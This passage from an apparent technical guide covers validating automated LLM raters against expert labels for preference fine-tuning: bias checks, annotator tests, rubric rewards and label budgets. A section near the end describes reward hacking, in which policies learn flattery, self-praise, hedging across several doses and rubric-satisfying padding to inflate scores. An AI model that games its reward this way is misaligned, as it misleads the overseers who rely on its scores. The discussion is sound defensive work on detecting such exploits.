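Many models favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so teams usually ask twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the results. Suppose the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The average is 60%, a slight preference for that answer, and most of its lead in the first order came from its position. Teams can also sample several replies and take a vote, which reduces the effect of randomness but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

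In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat model on both human and automated labels. People judged helpfulness, while a language model decide which of two answers was less harmful according to a short list of written principles. When the language model reasoned before its verdict, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and training went better once the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and automated labels directly. People preferred summaries from a model trained on automated labels to those of the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels.

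Most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so these results are weak evidence about cardiology. Automated labels have since become routine in research. For example, a language model judged every pair in the active selection experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. Developers are more careful about expert work. OpenAI published an automated grader with GDPval in 2025, but Patwardhan and colleagues call it experimental and do not consider it a full substitute for industry experts.

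### Common errors and how to find them

Position bias is the easiest error to check. The team runs the rater on all 400 training pairs in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. If it changes on 80 pairs, the rater has no stable preference on a fifth of them, and the averaged labels for those pairs will be close to ties. The check doesn't measure accuracy, so a rater can pass it and still be wrong on every pair.

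Automated raters also tend to prefer longer answers. One test is to pad an answer with a paragraph that only restates it and see whether the rater prefers the padded version. Another is to check whether the rater agrees with existing expert verdicts less often when the experts chose the shorter answer. Suppose the experts chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the rater agreed with them on 52 of those 60 but on only 18 of the other 40. Its overall agreement is 70%, compared with 60% for always choosing the longer answer, but it agrees with the experts less than half the time when they chose the shorter one.

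An automated rater's preference for its own style is harder to detect. OpenAI built the GDPval grader on GPT-5, and its verdicts matched the experts' less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models' work, which is harder to judge. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was smallest for other companies' models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own answers.

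Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a rater can also learn to prefer another model's style. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model as raters, one on verdicts and reasons written by GPT-4 and the other on those written by GPT-3.5. On a general test, the copies matched human verdicts about equally often, at 70.0% and 69.5%. The researchers then used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model a better one. The copy trained on GPT-4's labels chose the better answer 18% of the time, and the other copy 27%. Both scored below the 50% expected by chance, but training on GPT-4's labels made the problem worse. A smaller gap remained when the researchers trained only on examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, so some of the bias must have come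 from the written reasons.

To test for this, the team can compare how often the rater and the experts choose answers from the rater's own model family. If each prompt has four candidates from the policy and two from other models, about 53 of 100 random pairs will contain one policy answer and one outside answer. If the experts choose the policy's answer 50% of the time and a rater from the same family chooses it 65% of the time, that 15-point gap is near the limit of what the team could detect with 53 pairs. Using a rater from a different family is simpler, provided that its developer didn't train it on labels from the policy's family.

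Planted errors, like those in the trial for hiring experts, test whether the rater has the domain knowledge it needs. An expert changes one thing in a good answer, such as a dose or the date a law took effect, and the rater chooses between the two versions. The right choice is known in advance, so nobody has to judge the pair. Each kind of knowledge should be tested separately, because a model can be strong on one and weak on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared models with human annotators on photographs of skin lesions. The models could stand in for the annotators on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which also matter for recognizing melanoma.

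Sometimes the rater has the knowledge but hasn't seen the relevant document. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), an assistant was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

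The study tested three automated judges on claims that people had checked against source documents, with and without giving the judges those documents. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge without the sources did worse than the cheapest judge with them, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

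Kumar and colleagues found a large gain from showing the rater the source, although they work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed. More material doesn't always help. Raters shown only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors found with the full text, and adding a correct reference summary to a news article removed most of the benefit of showing the article. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. The team can check its own rater by running the same pairs with and without the patient's file. If the verdicts hardly change on cases that depend on the file, the rater isn't using it.

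### Why more labels do not remove a shared error

When many people label data, their individual slips partly cancel. A thousand labels from one automated rater come from one set of weights and one prompt, so the same weakness affects all of them. If the rater misjudges a preference by an amount $b$, and its verdicts vary around that wrong value with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of an estimate from $n$ labels is

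$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more automated labels reduces the sampling error but not the rater's bias. Suppose the experts choose the more cautious of two answers 60% of the time and the rater chooses it 45% of the time. With 400 automated labels, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points around 45%. With 40,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.25 points, but the estimate is still about 15 points too low. An estimate from eleven randomly chosen expert verdicts has a standard error of about 15 points around the correct 60%. Those verdicts take less than three hours of expert time, and for this question they give about as accurate an estimate as any number of automated labels could.

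Overall accuracy doesn't show how serious such errors are. Two raters could each pick the better answer on 75% of comparisons but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the first makes its mistakes at random. By the formula $n(2p-1)^2$ from the discussion of expert reliability, 10,000 of its labels are worth 2,500 error-free ones, far more than the experts could supply. The second is wrong on every comparison about drug interactions, which make up a quarter of the cases, and right on all the others. A policy trained on its labels will learn the wrong preference about drug interactions, and more labels will reinforce that preference.

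Feedback with a consistent fault can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it comments raised the share from 84% to 87%. In practice, judges normally see the user's request, but in an exploratory test the damage was almost as great when the judge saw the request without those instructions. The experiments tested revision rather than training, though training also pushes a model repeatedly in the direction of its feedback.

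Using a panel of several models helps only if they make different mistakes, just as with experts.

### How automated raters compare with experts

In GDPval, experts compared two or more pieces of work on the same task, such as a spreadsheet by a model and one by a professional in the field. Since each comparison took them over an hour on average, an accurate automated grader would save a great deal of time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If $H$ is the expert's score and $A$ the grader's, agreement is the average of

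$$1 - |H - A|$$

Opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts as 0.5. Over three runs, the grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

The small gap between the headline figures of 66% and 71% can mislead, because the metric gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. If experts declared ties on 20% of comparisons (an invented figure), a grader that always answered "tie" would score 60%. Agreement was also highest on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from an expert's and less likely to win. When most verdicts go the same way, graders agree more often by chance, which kappa and alpha would correct for. Patwardhan and colleagues considered both less applicable because their scores are ordered, although alpha can account for order.

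The equations from the discussion of expert reliability give a rough idea of what the five-point gap means. If there were no ties and all errors were independent, experts who agree with each other on 70.8% of comparisons would each be right 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them on 65.7% would be right 74% of the time. Each of the grader's judgments would then carry about 57% as much information as an expert's. That is still good value given how little the grader costs, as long as its errors are random.

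The figures leave out 12 of the 220 published tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python, sometimes displayed documents in the wrong fonts and had trouble with sounds other than speech. The figures also omit every attempt in which the grader hit a system error or returned no valid score. A team that plans to use such a grader on all its data should count those failures too.

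Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result for the automated rater in *EuroExec*, though they interpret it differently. Their 47 experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe and judged answers from six models. Two experts graded each answer, and reading all six answers to one question took about five hours. Each expert ranked the answers, scored them on a five-part rubric and checked them against a list of requirements for that question. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not among the six models, did the same.

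The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two raters order 67% of pairs the same way. The percentages in the table were converted from tau in this way.

| How the answers were ranked | Two experts | Automated rater and one expert |
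|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 (67%) | 0.47 (74%) |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 (68%) | 0.48 (74%) |
| Checklist | 0.43 (72%) | 0.51 (76%) |

The automated rater agreed with an expert more often than a second expert did. Arnal and colleagues, who work for the company Sovrano AI, call this an artifact and argue that the rater produced a stronger correlation by exaggerating the differences between models. On the rubric, it gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the weakest 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

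Stretching the scale cannot raise Kendall's tau by itself, because tau depends only on the order of the answers. A simpler explanation is that individual experts are less consistent than the automated rater. If errors were independent, the direct rankings would imply that an expert orders 79% of pairs correctly and the automated rater 90%.

But the rater may have relied on recognizing each model's style, which would matter more for fine-tuning. Because the six models differed widely in quality, a rater that always put the strongest model first and the weakest last could agree with the experts quite often without following the argument in any answer. It would also exaggerate the differences between models. This shortcut isn't available in fine-tuning when the two answers come from the same policy, as they do in many comparisons. To settle the question, the study would have to report agreement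 on answers of similar quality. It also tested only one automated rater.

### The alternative annotator test

Neither study provides a rule for deciding when agreement is high enough. Calderon and colleagues propose one. Their alternative annotator test compares the automated rater with each human in turn, using the remaining humans as the standard:

1. Leave out one expert. On each comparison that expert judged, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same verdict as the one left out, and what share gave the same verdict as the automated rater.
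2. Count how often the automated rater does at least as well as the expert, $\rho^f$, and how often the expert does at least as well as the automated rater, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where the margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of automated labels.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The automated rater passes if it wins against at least half of them.

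The third step uses a t-test. For each comparison, let $d$ be 1 if the expert does better, −1 if the automated rater does better and 0 for a tie. With mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$ over $n$ comparisons, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose one of three experts judged 60 comparisons. The expert did better on 10, the automated rater did better on 8, and they tied on 42. Then $\bar d$ is 0.033. With a margin of 0.2, $t$ is −2.3 and the p-value is about 0.011. If the p-values for the other two experts are 0.004 and 0.20, the correction sets limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the three p-values, from smallest to largest. The two smallest p-values are below their limits, so the automated rater wins against two of the three experts and passes.

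Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, with a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are trusted experts. In their experiments, models passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. The argument for 0.2 is that expert time is expensive, so a cheaper substitute need not be quite as good. A medical team has reason to choose a smaller margin, because a wrong label about a dose is just as harmful when it comes from a cheaper rater. The team should choose the margin before it sees the results.

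Failing the test does not prove that a rater is worse than the experts. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of conversations, none of the six models passed. But GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of items, and the experts agreed with each other on 66%. These figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o is useless as a rater. All six models are also old now.

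*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluates newer automated raters with a different version of the alternative annotator test. The original works best when the same people judge every item, whereas this version needs three verdicts per item, which can come from any members of the pool. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, replaces one of the three human verdicts on each with the automated one, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The rater passes if the replacement increases disagreement, measured as $1 - \alpha$, by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. In the example's held-out set, where alpha is 0.42, the mixed panel's alpha would have to stay above 0.36 after the same allowance.

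Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the automated raters passed in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. On the Loneliness dataset, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best automated rater lowered it to 0.61, so high agreement among people doesn't mean that a model can judge the task. Letting the model reason before its verdict did not raise the overall pass rate, but taking a majority vote over different prompts raised it slightly.

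One image dataset came with correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Most of the datasets in which people compared generated images, speech or video had human alphas below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against applying the test there, because passing means little when people barely agree. The test also can't reveal errors that the rater shares with the humans, because their ratings are its only standard.

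### What 100 held-out pairs can decide

If the automated rater agrees with the experts on 70% of the 100 held-out pairs, the margin of error is again about 9 points either way. So 100 pairs are too few to distinguish a rater with 66% agreement from one with 71%, both figures from GDPval.

The disputed pairs also carry no information about the rater's average agreement. On the 29 pairs where the experts disagree, the rater matches one of them whichever answer it chooses, so it always scores half. If it contradicts the experts on $m$ of the 71 pairs where they agree, its average agreement with an expert is

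$$\frac{71 - m + 14.5}{100}$$

No rater can score above 85.5%. To equal the experts' own 71%, a rater has to match their shared verdict on 56 or 57 of the 71 pairs on which they agree, or about 80%. A rater that scores 66% matches it on 51 or 52. Showing reliably that this five-point gap is real would take roughly 830 pairs with two expert verdicts each, or about 415 expert hours, which is more than twice the team's budget.

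The alternative annotator test is also weaker with only two experts per pair. When one expert is left out, only one person remains as the standard, so the test just compares two agreement rates. Calderon and colleagues consider this version less reliable because it depends on individual biases. A third verdict on every held-out pair would take another 25 hours, a quarter of the time reserved for training. That could be worthwhile for a team that plans to train mostly on automated labels. The example team keeps its original split and uses the held-out set to rule out raters that are clearly worse than the experts.

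Before using the held-out set, the team can choose between automated raters and prompts on the first 300 training comparisons, which were picked at random and will have expert verdicts anyway. The margin of error on those comparisons is about 5 points. If the team instead tried five equally good raters on the held-out set and kept the best, luck alone could make the winning score about 5 points too high on average.

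### Rare cases that an average conceals

If 5% of the comparisons involve a dangerous error, the held-out set contains about five of them. An automated rater that gets all five wrong loses only five points of agreement with the experts, which is within the margin of error. Even if it gets all five right, its true failure rate on such comparisons could be as high as 45%.

The alternative annotator test has the same weakness when one label is very common. In one set of news summaries, expert annotators gave 89% the top score for consistency with the article. Calderon and colleagues point out that a rater that always gave the top score would pass, because it would tie with the experts on nearly every item. The experts in the example also report whether each answer contains a major error, and a rater that never reported one could pass for the same reason.

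Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its label is. If 10 of 100 answers contain a major error, those 10 then count as much as the other 90 together. This makes the failure visible, but the result depends mainly on those 10 answers, and the full sample gives only about as much precision as 36 equally weighted answers would.

Results can also differ between groups of people. Four models passed Omar and colleagues' test on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. In a pool of experts, an average could similarly hide a model's failure to match the raters in a minority specialty.

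A larger random sample would find few such failures for the time it takes, because most of it consists of ordinary cases. The team can instead build 30 pairs with planted dangerous errors. If each pair takes five minutes, this takes two and a half hours, the same time as ten judgments. If the rater gets all 30 right, its failure rate on errors of this kind is probably below 10%. If it gets two wrong, the rate could be nearly 20%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the set should include mistakes that the experts found in real answers.

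### Accepting or rejecting a rater

The team may accept the automated rater for some kinds of comparison and not others. It writes down its limits before the final test, gives the rater everything the experts saw, and fixes the exact model version and prompt. It runs the checks for position, padding and missing context first because they take no expert time. It then tests the rater on the planted errors, and only if the rater passes does the team run it on the held-out set, which it does once.

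In the example, the team could reasonably reject any rater that misses more than two of the 30 dangerous errors or matches the experts' shared verdict on fewer than 50 of the 71 pairs. For raters that pass, the team reads all the disagreements with the shared verdicts and sorts them by specialty, length and type of error. The labels are probably safe to use in bulk if the disagreements are scattered, but if they cluster in drug interactions, the experts should keep judging those cases. A rater that falls short may improve with a written rubric, and the team can use a small number of expert verdicts to correct a known bias statistically.

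The rater is accepted only for answers like those in the test. In GDPval, agreement between the automated rater and the experts was lower for more capable models, and a policy trained on a rater's labels may also learn to produce answers that the rater scores too highly. The team should therefore also run the rater on the 150 comparisons from the final check, in which the experts judge the trained model's answers. If the rater's labels show a clear improvement and the experts' judgments don't, the team should stop using the rater's labels.

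## Turning expert knowledge into rubrics and examples for an automated rater

When an expert compares two answers, the team gets one label. If the expert also writes down the rule behind the choice, an automated rater can apply it to as many answers as the team can generate. Annotated examples can serve the same purpose, because the rater can read a few expert-judged cases before it judges a new one. Either way, the team pays for the expert's time only once. However, a careless rule does more damage than a careless verdict, because it spoils every label that depends on it.

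### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric breaks the question "is this answer good?" into criteria that a rater can check one at a time. In this invented example, a user asks whether his elderly father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A reads: "He should avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer." Answer B reads: "He can take ibuprofen for a few days, although it raises the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is an alternative, but regular use calls for extra blood tests. Black stools need urgent care." An expert has written five criteria and given each a weight from 1 to 5.

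| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 5 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that regular paracetamol calls for extra blood tests | 3 | No | Yes |
| Names a warning sign of bleeding | 2 | No | Yes |

The automated rater gives a verdict $s_j$ on each criterion, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

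$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade AI agents on professional tasks. Answer A earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of 15 points, a reward of 0.67. In reinforcement learning, this number replaces the reward model's score. For DPO, the team scores two answers and treats the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer.

Answer B also earns 10 of 15 points, although it gives the wrong advice. In a weighted sum, points for minor criteria can offset a dangerous error. Such errors can be penalized with negative points, as in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. With an extra criterion of −10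 for calling ibuprofen acceptable, answer B would fall to zero and answer A would keep its 0.67.

Another solution is to rank the criteria instead of adding them up. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compare two legal answers first on whether each was right to attempt an answer at all, then on whether the source passages support it, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The answer that does better on the first criterion where they differ wins. If the advice on ibuprofen were ranked first, answer A would win whatever else answer B contained.

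*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on rubric scores. A language model wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers. On HealthBench questions, the policy scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one rewarded with a single overall rating. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which probably favors a policy trained on rubrics, so the gain could be smaller if doctors judged the answers.

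### What a rubric costs

Writing a separate rubric for each prompt takes a lot of expert time. Each of the 200 tasks in *MKA* took an expert three to eight hours, including assembling the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. The rubrics averaged 71 criteria. At that pace, the example team's 100 training hours would cover between 12 and 33 tasks.

Reusing material that experts have already written takes less of their time. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a language model to help turn instructors' written solutions to business school cases into rubrics for 615 questions, with about 14 criteria each. Franzone and colleagues started from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Each question had six versions, three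 with the supporting passage among the search results and three without it, and four language models answered every version. An automated rater labelled the 2,400 answers, and the ranking rule turned them into 1,220 preference pairs. The other two thirds of the 3,600 possible comparisons were ties.

When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other raters' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed, so the labels depend little on which model does the rating. But all the raters were language models, so this agreement can't show that a lawyer would choose the same answers.

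The example team can write one rubric for the whole task, with perhaps a dozen criteria, and add a line or two for prompts whose answers depend on a particular fact. Most of the criteria come from the reasons experts gave in the pilot, such as the one about the standard warning, which two experts wanted and three thought optional.

Experts often find it easier to say that something matters than to say how much, so the team can estimate the weights from the training judgments. It can use the feature-based Bradley–Terry model from the discussion of active selection, with the verdicts on the criteria as the features. With 12 criteria and 400 judgments, there are about 33 judgments per weight, which makes estimation far easier than fitting a network with billions of weights. But the estimate will still be poor for any criterion that rarely separates the two answers, such as one about a rare danger,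 so the team should set those weights by hand.

### Where the disagreement goes

Raters who check fixed criteria can agree almost perfectly. In *MKA*, three experts independently graded one piece of work on each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria. Experts in GDPval, who had to say which piece of work was better, agreed on 70.8% of comparisons.

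Much of this gap comes from what graders were asked to do. A criterion in *MKA* names the expected value, the allowed tolerance or the required field, so a grader only has to check the response against it. The expert who wrote the rubric and the one who reviewed it had already made the difficult decisions, such as which value is correct and how much it matters. The 99.8% figure doesn't measure whether another expert would have written the same rubric. The study also covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, which left out many minor ones.

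Patel and colleagues tested the earlier step with three annotators who had experience grading business students. Each annotator wrote a rubric for a question and used it to grade a model's answer before seeing the automated rubric or score. They often gave the same answer different amounts of partial credit. The automated scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order.

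When the annotators later reviewed the automated versions, they called all the rubrics and 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred the automated score or considered it as good as their own. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because people can find a rubric reasonable even if they would never have written it themselves. The figures also come from only ten answers, which all three annotators graded.

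A rubric moves disagreement from the verdicts to the criteria and weights, where it is easy to overlook. If a single cardiologist writes the example team's rubric, every automated label will reflect that person's priorities, and the raters' near-perfect agreement will make the labels look more objective than they are. Two experts should each draft a rubric for the same five prompts and use it to score the same answers. If the scores differ, the experts can compare criteria. In the pilot, some experts put speed first and others put caution first. In the rubrics, a dispute like that will appear as different weights, and the team has to settle it and record who decided.

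### How often the automated rater misreads a criterion

With fixed criteria, an automated rater comes close to the experts. The one in *MKA*, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. It could open the files, look at the pages and inspect spreadsheet formulas. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most had passed. If such errors are random, an answer whose true score is $s$ receives on average

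$$0.979\,s + 0.071\,(1-s) = 0.071 + 0.908\,s$$

The gap between two answers shrinks by about 9%, but the better one stays ahead on average.

All-or-nothing scoring is much more sensitive to such errors. A perfect answer to a task with 71 criteria would pass all of them only about 22% of the time ($0.979^{71}$) if the errors were independent. Singh and colleagues chose not to report the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion, partly because one rater error can change the result. For the same reason, the example team should let only a few criteria, those covering dangerous mistakes, cancel the whole reward when failed.

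An automated rater's individual scores can also be unreliable even when its averages are good. Patel and colleagues had three automated raters grade the same answers from three models. All three raters ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions. The overall ranking is enough for a benchmark, but fine-tuning depends on the less reliable per-question rankings because it rewards one answer over another on each prompt.

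### Giving the rater annotated examples

Some expert knowledge is hard to put into criteria. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead gave automated raters up to eight human-judged examples similar to each new comparison. Each example included notes on what the user wanted and how to judge that case. Language models drafted the notes, and annotators corrected them. Several models then judged each new comparison repeatedly, and the researchers combined their verdicts.

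The method was tested by relabelling comparisons from a human-verified "gold" set and counting how often the new label matched the old one. The set included objective items, which had checkable answers, and subjective items, on which people could reasonably differ.

| Who or what made the new label | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
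| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

The test behind the last two rows favours the guided models in two ways, so it is weak evidence that they judge better than people. First, the examples came from the same gold set as the items being relabelled. Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but two pairs of answers to the same prompt could both remain, and their account of this test doesn't mention excluding an item or closely related ones from the search for examples. A model shown the same question with its verdict has a much easier task. Second, the annotators who made the gold labels could use search engines and language models, while the people in the last row could not, which explains part of their shortfall.

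Training results avoid the first problem because the researchers scored the reward models on separate public benchmarks. In the first round of data collection, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Adding retrieved examples raised it another 0.9 points, while human curation raised the starting score by 2.3 points. After eight rounds, the full process reached 83.0, and a version without human guidance reached about 74.5. Human guidance clearly helped, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the retrieved examples, since the full process also included the human-verified comparisons.

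These annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, and the team verified hundreds of thousands of comparisons. An expert project has only a few hundred, so the example most similar to a new comparison will often not be very similar. If each expert is right 82% of the time, one or two of every eight examples will have the wrong verdict on average. The best examples include a written reason, which lets the team spot a mistake before the automated rater copies it.

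The example team can use its first 300 training comparisons to measure whether retrieved examples help the rater. For each comparison, it removes near-copies and retrieves examples only from other prompts. It then checks whether, across all 300, the rater agrees with the expert more often with examples than without. The held-out set must never supply examples.

### Letting models' disagreements show where the rubric is unclear

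When several language models read the same rubric and reach different verdicts, the wording may be at fault. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this to improve a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks with an early version. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark by

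$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose category $c$. $D$ is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split evenly between two categories and 1 when each chooses a different one.

Two education experts then gave feedback on the disputed material in three ways, and a language model used that feedback to rewrite the codebook. The table shows how well the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks. Where the researchers tried several versions, the table shows the best result.

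| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's draft | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | part of about 300 hours | 57.8% |

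Editing the model's draft achieved almost nothing, though it is probably the first thing most teams would try. When it wrote the draft, the model had no information about which side the experts would take in each dispute. Labelling real cases provided that information, and most of the improvement came in the categories where the models had disagreed most.

The experiment supports having experts who know the task judge disputed cases and explain their verdicts, while a model does the drafting. It does not show that three hours of feedback can replace six months of work, because the same two experts had already spent those months on the project and drew on what they had learned. They also edited first and labelled last, and they wrote their own version for people, whereas a language model wrote the revised ones for language models to follow.

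The example team can have several models apply its rubric to a thousand unlabelled answers, then find the criteria on which the models disagree most often. If an expert needs six minutes to check an answer, checking 40 disputed answers takes four hours, as long as 16 comparisons. This search misses any criterion that all the models misread in the same way. To find such criteria, the team should also look at training comparisons where the models agree with one another but not with the expert.

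### How a policy exploits the gaps

A rubric that works well for grading can fail in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Patel and colleagues point out that their rubrics don't check for false or unsupported statements outside the listed criteria. In the warfarin example, an answer that met all five criteria and then recommended stopping warfarin for a week would still receive full marks. Training on such a rubric does nothing to discourage these additions, and it encourages longer answers that touch on every possible criterion.

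The policy can also exploit the automated rater's mistakes. Many of the false passes in *MKA* occurred when the right value appeared somewhere in the work but the model gave a different one as its final answer. A policy could therefore learn to mention several doses. Such mistakes affect training more than their average rate suggests. If the policy samples eight answers that all fail a criterion, and the rater has a 7.1% chance of wrongly passing each, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets the point. That answer then gets a higher reward than equally bad ones, and training makes whatever wording misled the rater more common.

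*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, reports that early in training, policies learned to begin by complimenting the user or end by praising their own answers. The researchers looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards, identified these habits and wrote an additional rubric to penalize them.

The preference pairs that a rubric produces can also teach a model a shortcut. Franzone and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in their legal data differed systematically in length, so a model could choose by length instead of checking the evidence. Adding pairs balanced for length substantially improved the trained models. The best combination, which also included general preference data, raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained model. Before training, the example team can check how often always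 choosing the longer answer, or always choosing the shorter one, would match the rubric's preference.

High scores can also come from criteria that no longer distinguish good answers from bad. On the business cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average but gave a complete answer to only 49.6% of the questions. Singh and colleagues therefore separated the criteria that four older models reliably met from the rest. Four newer models scored above 95% on the first group and between 50% and 57% on the second. A criterion that every sampled answer meets adds the same amount to each reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. The team should still monitor that criterion, because training on the others could make the policy less likely to meet it.

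Several precautions take little expert time. The rubric can subtract points for dangerous advice and for giving several conflicting values. A separate automated check, with access to the patient's file, can look for major errors that the rubric doesn't cover. The team can leave a fifth of the criteria out of the reward and only measure them. If scores on the rewarded criteria keep rising while the others stay flat or fall, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the rewarded criteria instead of learning the task, a form of overoptimization. An expert should then read the ten highest-scoring answers, which takes about an hour, and write a new criterion for each trick they find.

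## Dividing the budget between expert labels and cheap labels

An automated rater that passes its tests can label thousands of comparisons for the price of a few expert judgments. The example team must then decide how much to rely on those labels and which comparisons should still get one of its 400 expert judgments for training. Cheap labels can also come from people such as medical students and junior lawyers, who charge less than experts but are right less often.

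### Three budget regimes

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced good labels at one imaginary dollar each and weak labels at ten cents. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions adapted from standard reading and reasoning tests. The good labels were the correct answers, and the weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. They trained the larger model first on weak labels and then on good labels for other questions.

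The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%. The last column is calculated from the prices, assuming each mix used the whole budget.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, share of all labels | Weak labels, share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
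| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of up to about $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and $512, a mix did better than either kind alone. At $257, the best mix had roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones. From about $1,024 upwards, it was best to spend nearly all the money on good labels. Weak labels help at first because most of them are correct. After enough of them, the model has learned most of what it can from them, and another dollar is better spent on a correct label.

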